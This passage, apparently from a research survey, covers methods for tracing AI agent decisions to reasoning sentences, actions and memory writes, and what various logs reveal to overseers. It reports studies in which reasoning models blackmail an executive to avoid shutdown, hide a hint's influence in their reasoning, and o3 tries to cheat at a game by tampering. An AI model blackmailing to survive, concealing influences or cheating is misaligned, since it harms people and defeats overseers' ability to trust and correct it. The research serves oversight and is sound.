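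counterfactual importance of Sᵢ = D[p(answer | Tᵢ, where Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, p and q. It is the sum of p(x) × log[p(x)/q(x)] over all answers x, and it is zero when the distributions are the same.

Suppose 80 of the 100 runs with the sentence answer 19 and the rest answer 20. In 60 of the 100 runs that start just before the sentence, the model writes an equivalent one, and 48 of those runs answer 19. In the other 40, it writes something different, and 16 of those runs answer 19.

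| Runs counted | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Divergence from runs with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| All resamples | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Only resamples with a different meaning | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The last value is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) = 0.38, using natural logarithms. Including the equivalent sentences makes the original look much less important. The stricter test has drawbacks, though. Divergences don't add up to a total, and they have no sign, so a developer has to look at the answers to see which way the sentence shifted them. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the score is unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

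### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and they used a language model to sort the sentences by function.

When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier," had the highest counterfactual importance. The calculations often followed from an earlier plan, so the model tended to produce them again. The results were similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems.

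The researchers also measured how one sentence affects the probability of a later one. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later check by 0.22, so an update can also matter because it makes later updates less likely.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran a larger study with Qwen3 models, using 50 continuations at each step. They measured how much each step changed the probability of the model reaching its original answer, without filtering by meaning. Relatively few steps had a substantial effect. In one trace, two similar sentences suggested checking for an error. The first had no effect, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the original answer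 from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise.

Expressions of doubt often mattered in correct responses, as in *Thought Anchors*. With Qwen3's reasoning mode on, calculations often mattered too, which suggests that the ranking of sentence types depends on the model or the measure. Many traces also had no decisive sentence. In 61% of responses in reasoning mode, the model was already more likely than not to reach the right answer at the first step. When it went wrong, it usually drifted towards the wrong answer (59% of incorrect responses), and less often made most of the shift in a single step (24%).

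Testing every sentence separately also produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, a trace of 144 sentences would produce about seven even if no sentence mattered. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for lasting shifts in the probability across neighbouring steps.

### Ideas that return

A model may also repeat a removed idea several sentences later. Suppose the courier's agent writes, "Rain would soak a parcel on the porch", and then chooses the garage with probability 0.9. A developer removes the sentence and resamples. In 80% of runs the agent has the same thought later and again chooses the garage with probability 0.9. In the other 20% the thought never returns, and the probability is 0.2. The average is

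0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Removing the sentence lowers the probability by only 0.14, which is the effect of one update. The probability differs by 0.7 between scratchpads with the idea and scratchpads without it, regardless of which update added the idea, so this comparison tests the effect of the state.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed measures for this problem. They used a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email, learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down, and finds messages showing that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence.

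Their resilience score counts how many rounds of resampling an idea survives. After removing a sentence, they search the new text for the closest match. If it is similar enough, they resample from there and repeat until the idea is gone or they reach a limit. Their stricter importance score, counterfactual++, uses only runs in which the idea never reappears in the rest of the trace.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003, and plans scored higher. All types of sentence had scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were probably rationalisations that did little to cause the blackmail, but caution that the text may not reflect what happens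 inside the model.

The high score for plans is harder to interpret. A trace that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, so part of the score comes from how the researchers selected the runs. Runs in which an idea does not reappear may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The stricter score, counterfactual++, also differs from leave-one-out on a finished scratchpad. Leave-one-out deletes a sentence but keeps the later ones, which the model wrote after reading it, whereas under counterfactual++ the model writes everything after that point without the sentence's idea.

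Some influences are too spread out for either test. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and collected 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the start of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The scratchpad therefore carried the hint's influence after the hint was removed, but no single sentence carried much of it. Some of the influence may have come from missing text, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint.

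### The model's own words and someone else's

Developers often test a model's written reasoning by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, such as doubt about a plan or concern about its ethics. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not.

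Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail or, in a second scenario, reported someone's misconduct. This was true of sentences written by hand, by other models, and even by the same model in other runs. On-policy sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

The model's immediate reactions to on-policy and other sentences differed less than the final outcomes did. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11.4% of on-policy sentences and between 24.5% and 27.6% of the others. It changed its plan after 67.4% of on-policy sentences, only slightly more often than after handwritten ones (64.7%). So the difference in final outcomes may come partly from the model returning to its original plan later.

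Mathematics was a partial exception. The model ignored 32.3% of on-policy sentences there but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, although on-policy sentences still had a slightly larger average rated effect. A correction to a calculation may depend less on the surrounding text than a doubt about a strategy.

If an overseer types a warning into an agent's scratchpad and the agent's behavior doesn't change, the agent might still have acted differently had it reached the same thought itself. But typing in a warning is the right test for an overseer who wants to know whether typed warnings work.

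### Resampling an agent's actions

Companies that sell access to the strongest models usually show only a summary of the reasoning and don't let outsiders restart it partway through. In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya reported a study that resampled whole actions instead. An action was either a tool call with its result or a reply to the user. Their agents played noughts and crosses against a program that was very hard to beat. An agent could spend points on a hint or cheat by tampering with the game.

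The researchers resampled 20 times before and after each action in four runs by OpenAI's o3. The decisive point was whether o3 tried to read the opponent's source code or went straight to a practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt returned only an error message. These results are approximate because, with 20 runs on each side, the standard error of a difference can reach about 0.16. The researchers call the evidence moderate, and they found no clear pattern for GPT-5. They add that a high score in one run may reflect a few rare samples rather than a general cause.

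A step's apparent effect also depends on what the changed run is compared with. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples one step of an agent's run, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with what actually happened. But this redraws every later step too, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses an artificial four-step run to show how serious this can be. Each of the first three steps is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4, a tool call, copies step 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, so steps 1 and 3 have no effect. In the run to be explained, steps 2 and 4 were both 1.

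| Step | Average outcome after resampling it, minus the actual outcome | Average outcome from just after the step, minus the average from just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 (no effect) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The scores in the first column don't distinguish step 1 from step 2. The second column uses the before-and-after comparison from *Thought Anchors*, which resamples all the later steps on both sides, and the irrelevant steps score zero. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which here is the tool call. Mahale points out that this method finds when the outcome became inevitable, which is a different question.

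With either comparison, resampling can give a low score to a step that affects the outcome. If step 4 always copied step 2, resampling step 4 would never change it, so step 4 would score zero even though it determines half of the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting each step's score together with how often resampling changed that step.

### Reliability and cost

Written reasoning is easy to restart because a developer only has to restore the text. Restarting an agent with tools also requires restoring its files, applications and other surroundings. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in 24 states of an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program took the actions, so no model added randomness. The restored copies agreed with each other in every state, but they differed from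 the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed all the differences. The differences had not changed the final grade, so checking only the grade would have missed the problem.

Even a correct restart can mislead if there are no unaltered runs to compare it with. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 62 failed runs from a random step, keeping the agent's original action. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations without any correction.

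Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to saved memory. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, evaluate a single rewrite of an agent's context by running the agent from the same point with the new summary and with a less compressed history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the data cover 590 such points, with three to five runs for each version, and that nobody measured whether the restored states matched. With five runs, a single success or failure changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the score for each rewrite is very rough. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most rewrites made a little extra work for the agent, while a small number caused severe harm.

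More runs would help, but they are expensive. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace in *Thought Anchors* needs about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. Macar and colleagues think the method suits later analysis better than live monitoring. Gerson and Aditya spent about $3,000 on their whole project, almost all of it on model access.

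Sampling only the agent's next action takes less compute. *AGORA* (2026) does this eight times for each past step it tests, four times with the full history and four times with that step removed. This made it practical to test 21,523 combinations of a past step and a current situation. But the test measures only the step's immediate effect and, like other leave-one-out tests, can miss the effect of information that another step repeats.

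## How can a bad decision be traced to a write, a stored entry or a retrieval?

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language-model agents existed. A program may crash millions of steps after the mistake that caused it, and by then the mistake has affected many variables. In the early 2000s, Andreas Zeller and Holger Cleve developed methods to find which part of a program's state causes a failure, and then when that part began to cause it.

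### Comparing a run that fails with one that works

*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) compares a failing run and a working run of the same program. A debugger stops both at the same point and lists every difference between their states. The method then copies half of the differing values from the failing run into the working one and lets it continue. If the program now fails in the same way, the cause is among the copied values; otherwise, the search moves to the other half. This procedure, called Delta Debugging, needs about ten tests for 1,000 differences when every test gives a clear result.

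Zeller's main example was a bug that made the GCC compiler crash on a short program containing "+ 1.0" but not on the same program without it. Partway through compilation, the two runs differed in 871 places. The first test changed 436 of them at once, and GCC stopped with an error message about its inconsistent state. Delta Debugging counts such a result as unresolved and tries smaller groups. After 44 tests, one difference was left, an extra node for the addition in the tree that GCC uses to represent the program. Just before the crash, the same search took 15 tests to reduce 1,224 differences to one, a link that made the tree loop back on itself. GCC followed the loop until it crashed.

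The courier firm's dispatcher could search the differences between the agent's morning and afternoon memories in the same way, running each test many times. Like Lipton's approach to contrastive questions, the search would find only causes that differ between the two.

### When one cause takes over from another

At any point in a failing run, some difference in the state causes the failure, so finding one doesn't tell a programmer where the mistake is. Cleve and Zeller therefore look for cause transitions in *Locating Causes of Program Failures* (2005). These are the moments when one variable stops being a cause of the failure and another becomes one.

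Cleve and Zeller's example is a program that sorts numbers. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The program passes its sorting function a list length that is one too high, so the function also sorts the next number in memory, which here is 0. They compared this run with one that sorts 9, 8 and 7 correctly. At the start, the failure depends on `argc`, which determines the length of the list. Once sorting begins, it depends on `a[2]`, the stray 0. The program copies that value to a temporary variable, `v`, and then to `a[0]`, the first number it prints. `argc` still has its original value at that point, but changing it would no longer affect the output.

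To find these transitions, the method runs Delta Debugging near the start and end of the run. If the two results contain different variables, it runs Delta Debugging again at a point in between, and repeats this until it can't narrow the interval further. It places the first transition within four lines of code, the last of which is the faulty call to the sorting function.

A write can be a cause transition without having a large telescoping share. Suppose a rewrite moves "heavy rain" from the courier agent's weather field into a general summary. The agent is as likely to choose the garage as before, so the rewrite's share is zero. But the rewrite is still a cause transition, because correcting the weather field would no longer change the agent's choice.

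Cleve and Zeller tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small programs. In 26% of the versions, a programmer who searched outward from the transitions could skip at least 90% of the code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The transitions included the exact location of the mistake in only 5% of the versions.

Tracing a bad decision is difficult partly because a cause need not be a mistake. The stray 0 causes the wrong output, but the mistake is that the program reads it, not that the computer's memory contains it. Zeller writes that an automatic search can find causes, but "the fault is in the eye of the beholder", because only someone who knows what the program should do can say where it went wrong. Tools that look for faulty updates to an agent's memory likewise need some standard of what the memory should contain.

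### A memory system as a graph of operations

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, use the correct answer to a failed question as that standard. They add short tracing statements to a memory system's code. These record each operation as it runs, such as extracting facts from a message, updating an entry or searching the store, and the texts it received and produced. The resulting graph links the operation that wrote a text to every operation that read it, even months later. When an operation edits an entry, the graph gains a new version and keeps the old one. The graphs average about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 connections.

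The aim is to find what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. This operation must have gone wrong even though everything it depended on was correct. Correcting its output must also be enough to make the final answer right, assuming every operation that depends on it then works perfectly. For example, if the system stored a customer's preference correctly and a later update overwrote it with a wrong one, the update is the faulty operation, even if the customer notices the error only weeks later.

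Deng and colleagues don't carry out this correction because replaying hundreds of later messages for every suspect operation would be impractical, and a later operation might fail anyway. The definition assumes that later steps work perfectly, so an operation can count as the cause even if repairing it alone would not have changed the agent's answer.

A language model looks for the faulty operation using the failed question, the correct answer and tools for inspecting the graph. A text search first picks out up to eight original messages that probably contain the necessary information. The model then follows that information forward, moving from each operation that handled it correctly to the operations that used the result, until it finds one that lost or distorted the information. The people who labelled the test cases had an interface that also let them trace a text backward to the operations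 that produced it.

The benchmark contains 40 failures from each of four memory systems. The long-context system keeps the conversation as one text of up to 32,000 tokens. The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system stores unedited passages and searches them. Mem0 extracts facts and can update or delete them later. EverMemOS also extracts facts, and searches in several stages. Three people labelled each failure. While collecting the 160 cases, they also found 70 apparent failures that the memory system had not caused, about 30% of all those they examined. In 67 of these, the benchmark's own answer or evidence was wrong, and in the other 3 the automatic grader was wrong.

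The table shows how often three methods found the right operation with GPT-5.4 as the investigating model. The first gives the model the last 600,000 tokens of the log. The second lets it search the log for words. The third follows the graph.

| Faulty operation found (%) | Reading the log | Searching the log | Following the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 0 | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| RAG | 52.5 | 87.5 | 65.8 |
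| Mem0 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| All four | 18.8 | 46.3 | 38.1 |

Following the graph did best on the long-context system and Mem0, where information more often gets lost early. Searching the log did best on the other two systems and used about 0.3 million tokens per failure, compared with 1.9 million for following the graph. According to Deng and colleagues, a model that can search tends to look for words from the correct answer and go straight to the operations near the end, which works well when the failure is there. Even when given the correct answer, no method found the right operation in as many as half the cases overall.

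Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and its accuracy on the LoCoMo conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the program that rewrote the prompts was given only the answering step, accuracy fell to 44.7%. The diagnoses also showed that Mem0's updates sometimes changed an entry's date but not its text, which someone comparing only the texts would miss.

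### Replacing one stage at a time

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that remember images as well as text. It divides their work into the stages of writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering. Broadly, a stage is at fault if a fact needed to answer the question is in its input but missing from its output, and the earliest such stage is the source of the failure.

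Unlike Deng and colleagues, they tested corrections. For 467 wrong answers by a system built on a small model with four billion weights, they replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the answer became correct. This traced 394 of the errors to a stage. Of those, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering.

They also put known errors into the memory of a larger model and followed them to the end of the conversation. Any change to a memory can alter later outputs by chance, so they compared each error with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences of the same records. Replacing a fact with a false one led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% for the harmless edits. Removing the fact did so in 28%, compared with 3%. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a false fact, the model quoted an affected record as its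 evidence. False facts raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, and by 10 points when other evidence was available.

In the repair system, the model that built the memory also looks for its own mistakes, without knowing the correct answer or whether its answer was wrong. It lists the facts that the question requires and checks whether the retrieved records contain them. If they are all there, any error is in the answer. If a fact is missing, the model checks the records that ranked too low for retrieval, down to the fiftieth, and then earlier versions of the records. A fact that appears only in an old version points to a bad update, and one that no version states correctly points to a bad write. The system then repairs that stage, for example by searching again or rewriting a record from the original conversation, and answers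 the question again.

On Mem-Gallery, a set of 1,711 questions about conversations with images, the repairs raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. They corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong. False facts were the hardest errors to diagnose. In two thirds of these cases, the model detected no error. When told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record appeared to support the answer. A memory that is consistently false can pass every check against its own contents, so finding the error requires outside evidence, such as the original message.

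### What a record of writes leaves out

In both of these studies, many failures began after the memory was complete. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing memory with three ways of retrieving it to measure how much each step matters. The memory held unedited pieces of conversation, extracted facts or a summary of each session. The system retrieved five entries per question by similarity of meaning, by shared keywords, or by combining both lists and having GPT-5.2 choose the best entries. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions from LoCoMo.

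| Accuracy (%) | Similarity | Keywords | Combined, then reranked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited conversation | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 | 72.7 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 | 66.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 68.7 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 | |

The averages for the retrieval methods span 20 points, from 57.1% to 77.2%, while those for the writing methods differ by only about 6. The paper's text puts the effect of writing at 3 to 8 points for any one retrieval method, but its results show about 8 points for similarity and reranking and 13 for keywords.

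When the agent stored extracted facts, changing the search from keywords to reranking raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.3%. The agent made the same writes in both cases, so explaining any of the 28-point difference requires a record of what the search returned, not just a log of writes or a copy of the store.

Yuan and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. Retrieval failures occurred on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination, while the model failed to use a relevant entry on only 4% to 8%. But their "retrieval failures" include cases where the memory never contained enough detail, which is a problem with writing. The unedited conversations avoid this confusion because they leave nothing out. For these conversations, retrieval failures fell from 35.3% with keywords to 11.4% with reranking. The rate for session summaries with reranking was 18.2%, and some of the extra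 failures probably come from details that the summaries dropped.

As retrieval improves, other errors make up a larger share of the wrong answers that remain. Misusing or contradicting the retrieved entries accounted for about 9% of wrong answers with keyword search over extracted facts, and about 39% with reranked conversation. These results come from one answering model and one benchmark, and the reranking used a stronger model than the one that answered.

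### Ranking causes or reading the run

An investigator who knows which kinds of failure are common still has to find out what happened in a particular run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares feature attribution with diagnosis from the record of an agent's steps. Its main test used 50 runs by OpenAI's o4-mini on TAU-bench Airline, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-5, which wasn't given the outcomes, checked each run against six rules, including that the agent should choose suitable tools and keep consistent track of the situation.

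Inconsistent tracking was the clearest sign of failure. GPT-5 found it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this problem and 73.5% of runs without it. These percentages imply 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper reports 22 and 28 elsewhere. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for any one rule, and the researchers checked six, which makes a chance finding more likely. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because those agents attempted more complicated steps.

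For the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success from the six results and ranked them using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Agreement with the user's intent ranked first, followed by consistent tracking. The ranking describes what predicts failure across all 50 runs, whereas an investigator can use the record of one run to find the step where the agent lost track of a booking.

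The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run, because they applied SHAP only to the six judgements that GPT-5 had already made from the records. Unlike Qian and colleagues, who used temporal gains, they did not score individual messages, tool results or memories. Their agents also had no long-term memory, so the study doesn't test whether either method can find a bad write from an earlier session.

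### Following one failure through the records

Suppose an agent orders lunches for an office and keeps notes about its staff. On 3 March, Dana tells the agent that she is allergic to sesame, including sesame oil, and it saves this correctly. It already has two other notes, that she is vegetarian and that she likes noodles. On 12 April, a scheduled job merges the three notes into one: "Dana is vegetarian, likes noodles and avoids sesame." On 20 May, the agent searches its memory for people who would like a noodle dish, and Dana's note is fourth of five results. The agent reasons that a little sesame oil in the dressing should be fine and orders the dish for her.

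| Point in the process | What the log has to contain | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Write, 3 March | Dana's message, the exact note saved, and a link between them | The agent recorded the allergy correctly |
| Storage, 12 April | The notes before and after the merge, and the program that merged them | "Is allergic to" became "avoids", and the mention of oil disappeared |
| Retrieval, 20 May | The query, the version of each entry at that time, and the full ranking, including entries that missed the cutoff | The agent received the merged note |
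| Use, 20 May | Everything the model received, the reasoning it wrote, and the order it placed | The agent read the note and treated it as a preference |

The merge is the faulty operation by Deng and colleagues' definition. To test this, the investigator restores the agent's state from 20 May and repeats the order 20 times with each of three versions of the memory. The agent orders the dish for Dana in 18 runs with the merged note unchanged, in 1 run with a corrected merged note that states the allergy in full, and in 17 runs with the three original notes.

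The logged rankings explain the last result. The original allergy note doesn't mention noodles, so the search returns Dana's note about liking them and misses the one about her allergy. The merge weakened the warning but made it easier to find. A telescoping score would give the merge a share of only 0.05, even though a correct merge would almost certainly have prevented the mistake. Undoing the merge would leave Dana in nearly as much danger, unless the developer also had the agent look up each person's allergies before ordering.

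The investigation also depends on how long the records last. The order came 38 days after the merge. If the store had deleted old versions after 30 days, the investigator would have found only the merged note and could not have told whether the agent recorded the allergy badly in March or the scheduled job damaged the note in April.

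## What does each kind of explanation show or hide from an overseer?

To explain the lunch order, the investigator needed the stored notes, the record of changes to them and the logs of what the agent retrieved. A reviewer who checks many agents every week has less time and may look only at an agent's current memory or only at the log of changes to it.

Suppose a company's accounts agent pays suppliers' invoices and keeps notes in memory. The table shows what a reviewer would learn from each record in five cases.

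| What happened | Current memory | Log of changes |
|---|---|---|
| A clean-up in March deleted the rule "Phone the supplier before paying into a new account" | No sign that the rule ever existed | The deletion, its date and the old text |
| Twenty notes each made the agent slightly more willing to pay without approval | The combined effect, if the reviewer tests for it | Twenty small changes |
| The agent saved a wrong account number in January | The wrong number, which looks like any other | Nothing in recent weeks |
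| The agent reworded all its notes last night but kept their meaning | Ordinary notes | A change to every line |
| An employee edited the memory file directly, and the log missed it | The edited text | Nothing, or a misleading entry |

### Deleted entries

Leave-one-out misses the deleted rule, just as it missed the refund limit that Tuesday's summary left out. The log records the deletion, and a reviewer can restore the rule and replay a payment to see whether the rule would have changed the outcome.

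But a log doesn't show whether a deletion helped or did harm. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and their solutions as examples. One of the deletion rules they tested removed a record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results.

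This rule raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the researchers judged results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. The harm could not be seen from the size of the memory. After the bad deletions, the memory held 1,115 records, compared with 1,083 when the agent deleted nothing, presumably because the language model approved more of the agent's later work for saving.

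### Twenty small changes

At the start of a month, the accounts agent pays a $5,000 invoice without approval with probability 0.10. It then saves twenty notes such as "Paid this supplier without approval, no problems", and each raises the probability by 0.03. The company has set an alert for any update that changes the probability by 0.10 or more. No update triggers it, but the total change is

20 × 0.03 = 0.60

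and the agent now pays without approval 70% of the time.

The telescoping shares add up to this total, and the alert misses it only because it checks each share separately. An alert on the running total since the last review would go off at the fourth update, when the total reaches 0.12. Leave-one-out on the final memory has the same weakness as the original alert. If the effects add up, removing any one note lowers the probability by only 0.03, and the reviewer would have to remove all twenty together to see the problem.

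The total is also much easier to measure than a single change. With 100 replays of each version, the standard error of a difference between two probabilities can reach 0.07, so a change of 0.03 can't be reliably distinguished from noise, while a change of 0.60 is obvious. Detecting a change of 0.03 with reasonable confidence can take about 2,000 replays of each version.

Some measures of change hide drift even when someone adds them up. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, uses the term interference for the expected divergence between an agent's policies before and after an update. In the notation used here,

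interference of update t = the average, over queries q, of D[π(sₜ₋₁, q), π(sₜ, q)]

where D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 2,785 candidate memories, with and without each one in the agent's context. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for sets with no action in common. For the invoice question, each of the twenty updates has a divergence of roughly 0.001, and together they add up to less than 0.02. The divergence between the first memory and the last is 0.30. Divergences also have no sign, so twenty steps in one direction look the same as twenty that cancel out.

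A running total also includes changes the company wanted. If a manager decides that the agent should pay small invoices on its own, someone has to approve the new behaviour and restart the total from there.

Xiong and colleagues observed a gradual decline of this kind. They compared agents that never added to their initial memory with agents that saved every task, only tasks a language model approved, or only tasks that passed a check against the correct answer.

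| Tasks completed correctly (%) | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Saves every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Saves what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Saves what passes a check against the answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents tended to copy a retrieved solution more closely when its task resembled the current one. An agent that saved everything therefore copied its own mistakes and then saved the copies. A test of this on the driving agent let it retrieve the same examples but replaced the saved solutions with correct ones. When the agent saved every task, the gap between this version and the original widened as the run went on. A log of that run would contain about 2,000 additions, and a reviewer would have no obvious reason to examine any particular one.

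### An old fault

Suppose the agent saved a supplier's account number with two digits swapped in January, and first uses it for a large payment in June. Every update from the past week has a telescoping share of zero, so a reviewer who looks only at recent changes might conclude that the memory didn't cause the error. Leave-one-out on the current memory singles out the account number, but it can't show that the number is wrong, so the reviewer has to check it against the supplier's invoice.

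In the 2026 version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues report that evaluations of later tasks can serve as free labels for the quality of stored memories. For example, if payments keep failing whenever the agent uses a certain record, that record is probably bad. But this method can't identify a bad record that the agent has never used.

Adding the right number may not fix the problem if the old one stays in memory. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts a psychology experiment in which people learn to associate A with B, and later A with C. Some still answer B, which psychologists call proactive interference (Inhar uses the word differently). *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents whose memories contain competing entries, and counts following a superseded state instead of a valid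 update as a failure. In such a case the latest change is correct but the old entry still determines the payment, much as outdated notes determined the outcome in the file-lock task.

### A rewrite that changes every word

When an agent rewords all its notes overnight, a comparison of the old and new versions marks every line as changed. Reading them side by side is slow, and a reviewer can easily miss one important change, such as "must get approval" becoming "usually gets approval", among hundreds of harmless ones. The reviewer can instead replay typical requests with both versions of the memory. If the agent makes the same choices both times, the rewrite probably kept what matters for those requests.

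An average over many requests can hide a rare but serious change. If a rewrite leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged on 98 of 100 requests and reverses it completely on the other two, the average divergence is only 0.02. A reviewer should look at the largest changes as well as the average.

How much a reviewer has to test depends on the design of the memory. Inhar argues that an update's effect depends on how much the updated parts of memory overlap with the parts the agent retrieves. If an update changes one section that the agent retrieves for 2% of its queries, the other 98% are unaffected. If interference is measured with a divergence that can't exceed 1, it is at most 0.02. A single summary that appears in every prompt has no such limit, which is why Inhar favours dividing memory into modules.

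The argument assumes that an update doesn't change which parts of its state the agent retrieves. Merging Dana's notes violated this assumption, because the merged note appeared in searches that had missed the original allergy note.

### A change that the log missed

An unlogged edit can also lead an overseer to blame the wrong update. Suppose the agent pays without approval with probability 0.15 under the last logged version of its memory. An employee then edits the file by hand, which raises the probability to 0.55. At ten o'clock the agent adds a harmless note, and the log saves the full text again. Someone who compares the saved versions will attribute the 0.40 increase to the ten o'clock update, although the employee's edit caused nearly all of it.

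To prevent this, the system can check before every write that the memory still matches the last logged version. It only has to store a short digital fingerprint of the text to do this. A mismatch shows that the memory changed between two known times, but not who changed it. The employee's edit might also have been a correction, so the reviewer still has to read the new text.

### Different questions about one action

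Even with complete records, a reviewer has to know which parts to read, and which parts those are depends on the question. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor asking why the agent was allowed to cancel needs the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while one asking where the reservation number came from needs the customer's original request.

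The researchers wrote 1,396 such questions about recorded agent runs. They cover the policy behind an action, the origin of a detail in it, how a failure spread and where unsafe behaviour began. Their method doesn't need access to the model that acted. It uses three small open-weight models and contrasts the action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the auditor is asking about, such as the reservation number. It then measures how sensitive each small model's preference between the two is to every token in the history, and gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

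token score = sensitivity × exp(similarity to the question / τ)

The number τ controls how much the question matters. Each step's score is the sum of its token scores, adjusted for length. If all three models rank the same step first, the system identifies that step as the source. Otherwise, another small model chooses among their top candidates.

On 1,041 test questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the large models tested. It took 7.4 seconds per question, while the fastest commercial model, GPT-4.1, took 10.5 seconds and was right 57.1% of the time. These times come from different hardware.

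To test whether the question mattered, Liu and colleagues varied it while keeping the history and the action the same. They scored a ranking 1 if the right source came first, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one ("Which visible step is the source of the target action?") and 0.36 with a question about another aspect of the action. The last set of rankings averaged 0.70 when scored against the source for that other aspect. A reviewer who asks only why the agent acted may therefore get a less useful answer than one who asks about a particular detail.

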